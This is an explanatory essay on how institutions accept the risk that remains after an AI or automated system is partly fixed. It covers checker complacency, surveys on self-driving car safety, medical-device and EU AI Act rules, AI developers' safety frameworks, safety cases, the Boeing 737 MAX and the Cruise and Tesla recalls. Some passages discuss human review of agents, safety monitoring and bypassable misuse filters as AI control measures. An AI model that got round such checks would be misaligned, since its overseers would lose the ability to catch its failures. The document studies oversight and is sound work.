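| Errors | 200 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 180 | 25 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 25 |

The rate of uncaught errors rises from 0.2% to 0.25% because the system's error rate falls by a factor of four while the share of errors the checkers miss rises by a factor of five. If use stays constant, a fix lets more errors through whenever the share missed rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. This fix would have helped if the checkers had still caught more than 60% of errors. If the hospital also doubled its use of the system, the number of uncaught errors would rise from 20 to 50.

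Complacency after a fix is a greater danger where an institution has been relying on careful checkers to make an unreliable system safe. If the checkers had caught only half the errors before the fix, 100 would have got through, and the improved system would be safer even with no checking.

The 50% in the example is only an assumption, but there are several reasons to expect checkers to catch a smaller share after a fix. One is that they have less to gain from checking. In Bansal's game, accepting an answer pays on average only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. A worker with no idea where Marvin fails gains nothing by accepting every answer before the update, but earns 1 cent per object afterwards, and so has no financial reason to check anything once Marvin improves. In a hospital, the incentive to stop may be stronger, because checking takes up the checker's time while the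 harm from a missed error falls on the patient.

The errors that remain after a fix may also be harder to notice. In the experiment by Park and colleagues on AI reasoning, people reported 69% of contradictions but only 39% of omissions. If 1% of a model's answers contained a contradiction and another 1% an omission, checkers with these detection rates would miss about 92 errors in 10,000 answers. A fix that removed every contradiction would halve the error rate, but checkers would still miss 61 errors, only a third fewer. They would catch 39% of errors instead of 54%, even if they checked as carefully as before.

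People who see a system's answer first may not judge it independently. In the first of Dietvorst's forecasting experiments on control, one group saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely. Their final forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average. The difference was 19 percentiles for people who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's and had to choose between the model and their own judgement. Seeing the model's forecasts helped people avoid very large errors, but the same influence could lead a doctor to accept a system's answer when it is badly wrong about a patient.

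### Ways to keep people checking

One remedy is to show people how certain the system is, so they can concentrate on its doubtful answers. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier work found that expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on an AI. But *The Belief Update Gate* reports that confidence cues and explanations did not consistently lead to appropriate reliance. It adds that learning how the AI's answers turned out can affect trust more than being able to understand the model.

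Much depends on whether the system is actually less certain when it is wrong. Suppose the improved system in the example flags the least certain 1,000 of its 10,000 outputs, and checkers catch 90% of the errors among these but none of the others. If the flagged outputs contain 40 of the 50 errors, only 14 get through, fewer than before the fix. If they contain just 20, then 32 get through, and the hospital would have done better with checkers who caught half the errors across all outputs, letting 25 through.

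Another approach is to tell people which failures remain. Kim and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which information about a system's limitations and errors helped people avoid both relying on it too much and abandoning it. Bansal and colleagues found that workers learned Marvin's errors more easily when the errors were not random and depended on few features. A doctor who is warned that a transcription tool omits allergies knows what to check, unlike one who is told only that it is wrong once in 200 notes.

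Hospitals could also change when checkers see the system's answer. Yin's participants had to make their own prediction first, which gives a checker a chance to notice when they disagree with the system. Kim and colleagues mention research in which adapting whether and when to show an AI's help led people to rely on it more appropriately, though they often found the task more complex and demanding. If the fix was supposed to save staff time, this change would use up some of the time saved.

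Finally, a hospital could plant errors. Adding 150 false outputs to every 10,000 from the improved system would bring the number of errors back to about 200, so checkers would again see one roughly every 50 outputs. This might keep them alert, and it would help the hospital measure how many errors they catch. If they found 75 of the 150, the hospital could estimate their detection rate at 50%, give or take about 8 percentage points. But the estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot. Planting invented drug names, for example, would teach the hospital little about how often checkers notice missing allergies. The hospital would also have to remove every planted error the checkers missed before anyone used the outputs to treat a patient.

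## Surveys of how safe people say AI must be

A hospital that has measured how many errors its staff miss still has to decide how many it can accept. Researchers have asked the public this kind of question, most precisely about self-driving cars, because human drivers are an obvious comparison.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 1,745 Americans. Half imagined that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and the other half imagined that the companies published safety data on their human drivers. Each person used a slider to show how much safer than the average human driver the car or driver would have to be before they accepted a ride. On this scale, 0% meant as many accidents as the average driver and 100% meant none. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. At 75% or 90% safer, significantly more people would ride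 with a human than with an equally safe car.

Shariff and colleagues attribute these demands partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's high opinion of their own driving. Someone who believes she drives much better than average has little reason to switch to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. The median respondent thought there would be 66% fewer accidents if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer.

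If overconfidence causes these demands, reducing it should lower them. The researchers tested this online with 1,925 people by telling half of them that people tend to overrate themselves, including as drivers. On average, these participants placed themselves at the 61st percentile of American drivers, compared with the 73rd for the rest. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Overconfidence may therefore explain little of what people demand of machines in particular.

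People may also judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same harm. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, cite research in which people considered crashes of self-driving cars more severe than equivalent crashes of ordinary cars, but also studies suggesting that people treat the two alike. Shariff and colleagues point to *betrayal aversion*, a particular dislike of harm caused by something that is supposed to protect. In a 2003 study by Koehler and Gershoff, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Betrayal aversion gives companies another reason not to exaggerate a fix.

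### Limits stricter than today's roads

Researchers can also infer a threshold from how people rate particular risks. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, did this with 499 people in China, and Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Participants read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes" and rated each risk on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". Half rated traffic with human drivers, and the other half rated traffic with self-driving cars.

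The researchers then compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups would accept. For deaths, self-driving cars had to be 4.7 times as safe as human drivers in China and 5.5 times as safe in South Korea. For crashes that only damaged property, the figure was 3.5 in both countries. The answers also show how far people's stated limits are from the risks they live with:

| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
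|---|---|---|
| Half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Half would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Actual deaths at the time | 85 | 188 |

Actual road deaths were more than 8 times the level that half of the Korean respondents would accept from human drivers, and about 90 times the level that half of the Chinese respondents would accept. Liu and colleagues note that people tolerate the extra risk because they need cars, and that many find such small numbers hard to judge. The ratio between the limits for self-driving and human-driven cars is probably more meaningful than either limit on its own.

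Waiting until AI meets these demands could lead to more deaths. Both research teams discuss a RAND Corporation estimate that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years. But both worry that early crashes would put people off self-driving cars, which would also lead to more deaths. The RAND estimate therefore supports early deployment only if this reaction is not too strong.

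### Fear of driverless cars since 2017

The American motoring association AAA regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2017, 78% were afraid, according to Fortune (2017). By that autumn the share had fallen to 63%. It rose to 73% in April 2018, after deaths in crashes involving Uber's and Tesla's driving systems. Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) shows that it was still above 70% a year later.

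Fear followed crashes less closely after that. The share of respondents afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. That rise came months before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The next survey came after that crash and a large Tesla recall, but CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) put the share at 66%. In 2025 it was 61%.

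The rise in 2018 looks like a reaction to the deaths, but fear changed by more in 2017 and between 2022 and 2023 without a comparable crash. Results could also differ by four or five points between surveys by chance alone if each sample is about the size InsideEVs reports for 2025, which is 888 people. An annual survey also cannot separate the effect of a failure from the effect of its repair when both happen between two rounds, as the Cruise crash and the Tesla recall did.

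Drivers surveyed by AAA were less afraid of self-driving vehicles in 2025 than in 2019. But *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach et al., 2026), a study for AAA's research foundation, found that people became less comfortable with robotaxis over the same period and more comfortable with fully automated trains. Malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation.

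The wording of the question also matters. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car. But Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis in a study by Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company. Someone can be open to trying a robotaxi and still expect to feel uncomfortable in it. The samples probably differed too, since 18% of people in the Cox study had used a robotaxi, while only 5% in Pew's survey had ridden in a driverless car.

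A safety fix would not address every objection. In an analysis of answers from 4,631 members of Pew's survey panel, about 85% expected driverless cars to lead to job losses, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026). Others may care more about who guarantees the fix. *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, reports an April 2026 poll in which 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The group campaigns for such requirements, and respondents did not have to say how strict they should be.

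### Low trust and growing use

Robotaxi services have grown despite these answers. In late 2017, 63% of drivers in AAA's survey were afraid to ride in a driverless car, at a time when almost no members of the public could. In 2025, 61% were afraid, even though companies were running robotaxis in several major US cities. That year, 53% said they would not hail a robotaxi, according to F&I and Showroom. But by February 2026, 5% of adults in Pew's survey had ridden in a driverless car, which represents about 13 million people.

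Driverless car companies can expand without most people's trust. In Pew's survey, 7% of adults said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, and another 16% somewhat comfortable. Together they are about 60 million people, many more than existing fleets could serve. The uncomfortable majority can still slow deployment by pressing for stricter rules, but refusing to ride has little effect while the fleets are small.

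People who have ridden in a driverless car are also much more comfortable with the idea. Pew Research Center found that 40% of them would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding may reassure people, or people who were already comfortable may be more likely to try it. The second explanation alone would account for the gap if comfortable people were about nine times as likely as others to have taken a ride. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly relaxed and perhaps came to trust the car too much. If that is common, people's answers before their first ride are a poor guide to how carefully they will watch the car later.

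### What holds developers back

Developers, unlike passengers, can respond to a failure by changing what the system is allowed to do. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools and take several steps on their own to reach a goal. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product, then described how their team had tried to control one.

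Developers' thresholds depended on the agent's job. One developer wanted an IT agent to score at least 80%, because below that it would be "actively harming your system". Another, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, said no mistakes were tolerable. When ranking risks, 14 developers considered how well the agent would do its task, 13 considered whether users would adopt it, and 11 considered whether it would comply with regulations.

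The developers' fixes often made the agents less useful. Fifteen developers restricted agents to predetermined actions, responses or formats, eight limited the tools that agents could use, and seven had people approve or revise what agents did. One team replaced a fully adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. Twelve developers described a trade-off between risk reduction and performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering cost.

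Restrictions such as human review are less likely to tempt anyone into reckless deployment, because they make an AI agent less valuable as well as less dangerous. The developer may be tempted later, when a better model makes it possible to remove the restrictions. Dropping human review, for example, could let more errors through than before, as can happen when reviewers become complacent.

Some developers did relax as systems improved. Lee and colleagues report that 14 developers judged risks partly by how robust they thought their models and tools were, and tended to give lower priority to risks involving components they trusted. One worried less about agents inventing function calls because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". Poorly understood fixes could instead raise a risk's priority. Another developer gave leaks of confidential data a high priority because nobody fully understood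 how to prevent them.

Better evidence might change what developers are willing to release. Ten developers had trouble assessing risks, and one who worked on a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell whether its answers were correct. Six acknowledged that their controls reduced risks but did not eliminate them. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, since many of them also relied on language models. One developer said that clients in high-stakes or regulated fields needed a record of every step an agent took.

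All 35 developers worked for one company and had experience reducing risks, so other developers may be less cautious. The counts show how many people raised a topic in conversation, and some who did not mention it may have agreed. These developers do not make the final decision on whether to deploy AI in a hospital or a bank.

### Whether a lower failure rate would change the answer

Researchers rarely ask people whether they would accept a system if it failed half as often. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) notes that studies of self-driving cars typically ask people to judge the technology on its own rather than against human drivers. The comparison can matter a great deal. In *U.S. Roads Feel Less Predictable as Driving Behavior Worsens* (2026), a survey by the insurer Nationwide, 40% of parents with teenage drivers said they would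 trust a driverless car over their teenager in certain situations.

The surveys in China and South Korea allow a rough estimate of how much halving the failure rate would raise acceptance. The share of people who accept a risk rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of how rare the risk is, so each halving adds about the same number of percentage points. A self-driving car that starts out as safe as a human driver has to become 4.7 times as safe in China, and 5.5 times as safe in South Korea, to be as acceptable as the human driver. That takes log₂(4.7) ≈ 2.2 halvings of the death rate in China and log₂(5.5) ≈ 2.5 in South Korea, so a single halving would close 40–45% of the gap in acceptance.

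This may overstate the effect, because each participant rated a series of risks and may have felt obliged to accept the rarer ones more readily. In a later study by Liu and colleagues, 273 South Korean students each read about only one taxi, which was as safe as the average human driver. On a scale from 1 to 10, their willingness to ride averaged 6.12 if a human was driving and 4.64 if the taxi drove itself. Another 120 young Koreans read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe, and their willingness averaged 5.58. The fivefold improvement recovered roughly two thirds of the lost willingness, although the two groups took part in separate surveys and may have differed in other ways. People still felt more fear and dread about the safer self-driving taxi than about the human-driven one.

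None of these participants read that the car had failed before and that engineers had improved it. News of a fix also reminds people of the failure, and laboratory participants often lose trust after seeing a system err. Researchers could separate the effect of this reminder from that of the lower failure rate by telling some respondents only the current rate, and telling others that the rate was twice as high until a recent repair. If the second group were less willing to use the system, the difference would show how much the old failures still counted against it. Researchers could ask hospital managers how many wards they would open to the system at each failure rate, and whether a doctor would still have to check its output.

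## The rules institutions use to accept remaining risk

Manufacturers, regulators and AI developers write rules for deciding whether an imperfect system may be used. Few of these rules set a numerical limit. Most specify who must estimate the remaining risk, what the estimate must cover and who judges the result.

### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices, including clinical software, generally follow ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and compares that risk with criteria the manufacturer set in advance. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must reduce it, preferably through safer design, otherwise through protective measures such as alarms, and as a last resort through warnings and training.

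If a residual risk exceeds the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the benefit of using the device. The standard defines benefit in terms of health and patient care, so expected sales do not count.

Suppose a manufacturer's criteria allow a dosing tool to cause one severe injury in 100,000 uses. The tool causes one in 20,000 but prevents one in 5,000. It prevents four times as many injuries as it causes, but the manufacturer can't use this to justify the risk while a practicable fix is available. The manufacturer then makes a fix that cuts the rate of injuries the tool causes to one in 80,000. This is still above the limit, but if nothing more is practicable, the manufacturer can now argue that the tool prevents 16 injuries for each one it causes. The standard thus lets a manufacturer sell a device with a known fault, but only if it has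 made every practicable fix.

A limit on risk per use does not account for how much people use the tool. If use grew more than fourfold after this fix, total injuries would rise. That increase may well be justified if the new patients benefit as much as the earlier ones, but the manufacturer's original comparison of risks and benefits would not show whether they do. The standard requires manufacturers to keep collecting information after sale, which should reveal such a change.

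Before higher-risk medical devices go on sale, an outside body examines the manufacturer's evidence and can reject its judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the US this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in Europe it is an independent assessor called a notified body.

Software makers may want to fix their products more often than regulators can review the fixes. A 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If an update fits the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

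This requires the manufacturer to choose the pass mark before it has an update to sell. But the plan protects patients only against errors that its tests can detect. A plan that tested only overall accuracy would let through an update like the one in the readmission example, which introduced errors on elderly patients. To stop that update, the plan could allow no loss of accuracy in any age group. The FDA also expects changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use. A fix may persuade more hospitals to buy the device, but the manufacturer can't use the plan to start selling it for a different disease.

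### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Under Article 9, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, and control those it can't eliminate. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be "judged to be acceptable".

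Article 9 of the EU AI Act does not set an acceptable level of remaining risk or specify who decides whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider usually decides, because most providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act assess their own compliance. Outside assessors examine some biometric systems and many products that already required outside assessment. Public authorities can intervene later if they find that a system presents a risk, even if it complies with the Act.

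The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, but it generally chooses these itself. A partial fix helps a provider comply only if the provider has reduced the risk as far as is technically feasible. The provider must repeat this process throughout the system's life. Unlike ISO 14971, Article 9 has no explicit step for weighing benefits, though a provider could argue that a risk is acceptable because people doing the same work make more mistakes.

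These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Developers' own frameworks

Bengio and colleagues report that twelve of the companies that build the most capable AI models published or updated rules for themselves in 2025, and that most risk management in the field remains voluntary.

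OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its safeguard requirements on what a model can do. It covers *severe harm*, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches a "High" level of capability in biology or cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development.

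For each deployment, OpenAI's staff write a report on the ways severe harm could occur, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders make the decision and a board committee oversees it. The group can also recommend other conditions of deployment. A filter too weak for a public release might be good enough for a release to trusted customers, so a partial fix may allow a limited release.

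Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after all safeguards and explain whether the benefits to the world justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. A better safeguard lowers the estimated risk, but the policy sets no fixed level at which the risk becomes acceptable.

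Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches their precautions.

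In other situations, Anthropic may argue that its own models add relatively little to the risks that other developers already impose. If this *marginal risk* argument plays a major role in a decision, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and by the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The argument may be correct for each company even when the combined risk is large. If five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, each can call its own contribution small next to the 8 points added by the others, while everyone faces a risk of about 10%.

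OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a lead author of the new policy writes that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, but that people easily got the impression it had bound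 itself to pause.

A company can also rewrite its framework just as the framework begins to constrain it. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was replacing the framework.

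Rewriting a rule does not necessarily weaken it. The 2025 text had promised an update before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. But a medical-device maker cannot replace a rule it finds inconvenient. In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards that would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

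### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six industries in the UK use them, and adapts the method to catastrophic risks from AI. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the outcomes it must prevent and argues that each is unlikely. An evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, then decides whether the total probability of catastrophe over a set period is below a limit. The paper uses 0.1% as an example and recommends lower limits for worse catastrophes.

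The developer can make the argument in four ways, by showing that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system reliably behaves as intended, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. A misuse filter is one such control, so the evaluator has to assess how hard it is to bypass. For a partial fix, the evaluator also has to add up the remaining risks.

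Suppose a system could cause a catastrophe in three ways, with yearly probabilities of 0.20%, 0.05% and 0.04%, for a total of about 0.29%. A fix that removes four fifths of the largest risk lowers the total to about 0.13%, still above a limit of 0.1%. But if the developer asks for permission for only six months, and the risk is spread evenly over the year, the risk for that period is about 0.065% and the system passes. If the developer then gets another six months on the same terms, the public faces the full 0.13% over the year. A limit therefore does little to cap risk unless it applies to a fixed length of time. The number of developers also matters, since twenty that each just met a yearly limit of 0.1% would together create a risk of almost 2% a year.

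Clymer and colleagues want evaluators to reassess a system before extending its permission, and auditors to withdraw the permission if new evidence undermines the case. They also recommend preparing an opposing "risk case" so that evaluators hear both sides, much as in a trial.

AI developers are some way from this. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover one stage of training and not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

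### The Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash

Aviation's greater rigour did not prevent a serious misjudgement in 2018. That October, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that MCAS, an automated flight-control system new to the MAX, had pushed the aircraft into a dive, apparently because of faulty sensor data. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover from such a dive. FlightGlobal notes that the order did not mention MCAS. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on the software.

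This was a partial fix that left the fault in place and relied on pilots to catch it. In a risk estimate completed on 3 December, the FAA assumed that 4,800 MAX aircraft would fly over the life of the programme and that 1% of crews would fail to carry out the order. The other 99% would react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). On these assumptions, the FAA projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes if nobody corrected MCAS. Bloomberg's *FAA’s Oversight of Boeing 737 Max Jet Slammed by Lawmakers* puts the projection period at 45 years.

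The 15 crashes were thus the residual risk with the instruction to pilots already in force. If every crew that failed crashed and no other did, the estimate implies about 1,500 dangerous malfunctions over those 45 years:

| Share of crews that fail | Projected fatal crashes |
|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 15 |
| 5% | 75 |
| 10% | 150 |

The FAA accepted this risk because it expected the risk to be brief. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, who took office after both crashes, said the analysis helped determine how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. According to Boeing, the FAA's review board considered the order and Boeing's guidance sufficient "until changes to the MCAS software could be implemented". Boeing also said its own analysis was consistent with the FAA's.

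A rough calculation shows why a short delay could seem acceptable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over their whole lives is one for every 320 aircraft. If 400 were flying at the time and each would last 30 years, that rate implies 1.25 crashes over the 30 years, or about 0.02 in six months. The figure looks small because the period is short, as in the invented safety case.

On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346. The FAA completed another assessment on 12 March and grounded the aircraft the next day. By the same rough calculation, the chance of a crash in the four months after the order was only about 1 in 70. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but more likely the true risk was much higher than its estimate. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports that Peter DeFazio,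 who chaired the House committee investigating the crashes, said the agency had "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety. The FAA replied that it had used the analysis to validate its order.

A stronger interim measure, such as simulator training, would have been expensive for Boeing. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, Boeing had agreed in 2011 to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the previous 737. If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest nearly $400 million. Training would also have been slow. Even in January 2020, when Boeing changed its mind and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and Southwest alone had nearly 10,000 pilots. The committee's account does not show that the contract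 influenced the FAA's order, but the contract is a reason to distrust Boeing's agreement that a notice to pilots was enough.

Congress later ordered a review of the FAA's risk method by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Flying magazine reports that the reviewers found gaps in the method and that the public could see too little of how it worked. If outsiders had been able to see the 1% figure in December 2018, they might have challenged it before the second crash.

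### Whose harm counts, and who judges it

Developers and society have different thresholds for deployment when developers bear only part of the harm. A rule can close this gap if it makes the decider count harm to everyone and if the decider applies it honestly. The rules above do better on the first condition than on the second:

| Rule | Harm that counts | Benefits that count | Who judges the risk acceptable |
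|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Injury to anyone, damage to property or the environment | Health and patient care | The manufacturer, often with a regulator's review |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | None named | Usually the provider |
| OpenAI's framework | Severe harm only | None named for judging safeguards | Company leaders |
| Anthropic's policy | Catastrophic harm only | Benefits to the world | Two company officers, sometimes the board and trust |
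| Safety case, as in Clymer and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | None named | An evaluator |
| FAA's estimate for the MAX | Fatal crashes across the whole fleet | None named | The FAA |

None of these rules allows a developer to offset other people's deaths with its own profit. But if the developer also estimates the risk, an optimistic estimate can have the same effect. Suppose a rule holds the developer in the dangerous-valley example to society's threshold of 3% instead of its own 10%. If the developer underestimates the risk by a factor of three, it will still deploy at true risks of up to 9%, so the rule removes very little of the valley. A partial fix makes such an error more likely, because the developer has to estimate how well the fix works before it has been used much.

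An outside judge makes this less likely only if the judge can check the developer's assumptions. The FAA did not profit from sales of the MAX, but it still relied on an untested assumption about pilots. According to the House committee, Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016 to give it much more control over the aircraft, but the FAA officials who set pilot training did not learn of this until after the first crash.

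The two AI companies' frameworks also leave out most of the failures that hospitals, courts and banks worry about. If a model gives one patient a fatal dose, that does not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, although the company addresses smaller harms elsewhere. For the failures these frameworks leave out, buyers have to rely on other law and their own checks.

A zero-risk rule would be the simplest way to stop developers from accepting risk on other people's behalf. The main argument against it is that it would keep out systems that make fewer mistakes than the people they replace. It would also give developers no reason to make a partial fix, since a system that failed once in a million uses would be as unlawful as one that failed once in ten.

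The strength of the argument depends on what the alternatives are. Passengers kept off the MAX could have flown on older airliners without MCAS, so keeping it in service mainly saved money and avoided inconvenience. A hospital with no specialist available at night may have no safe alternative to an imperfect diagnostic tool, while a hospital across town with a specialist on duty does. The same residual risk could reasonably be acceptable at the first hospital but not at the second. A single approval for the whole market cannot reflect that difference unless it restricts where the tool may be used.

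## Driverless cars recalled, repaired and returned to the road

US states that license driverless cars can limit how many a company runs, and where and when it runs them. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. At the request of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise halved its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night, while the department investigated.

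### Cruise: a crash and an incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged the woman, who was still underneath, about 20 feet.

Cruise employees met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that employees had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The employees did not mention the dragging. The DMV said it first saw that part of the video ten days later. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide.

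The repair took a few weeks. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash. The company estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 40,000 miles a year, the fleet would have between one such crash every two and a half years and four a year.

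Cruise's chief executive resigned that month, and the company soon cut about a quarter of its staff. It sent cars back onto the road in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but never resumed driverless rides for the public. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

The effect of the crash is hard to separate from that of the concealment. The DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the crash, and suspended it 11 days after getting the full video. But the video showed both that the car had done something much worse than the DMV had thought and that Cruise had not mentioned it. The 2024 penalties are clearer evidence about the effect of concealment. Cruise paid $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, for incomplete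 crash reports, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false one.

The crash alone would probably have led to some restriction, as the collision with the fire engine had. The concealment made it harder for Cruise to recover, because a software update could stop a car from dragging someone but could not show that Cruise would fully report the next failure. GM had spent over $10 billion on Cruise and might have withdrawn even without the crash or the concealment.

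### Tesla: a fix that relies on the driver

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021, after Teslas using it hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the US. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The update was meant to counter driver complacency, so its success depended on how drivers responded.

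In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. On the same day, it opened a *recall query* to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. It was concerned about crashes after the update and the results of its first tests of updated cars. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By May, NHTSA had counted 20 crashes involving updated cars.

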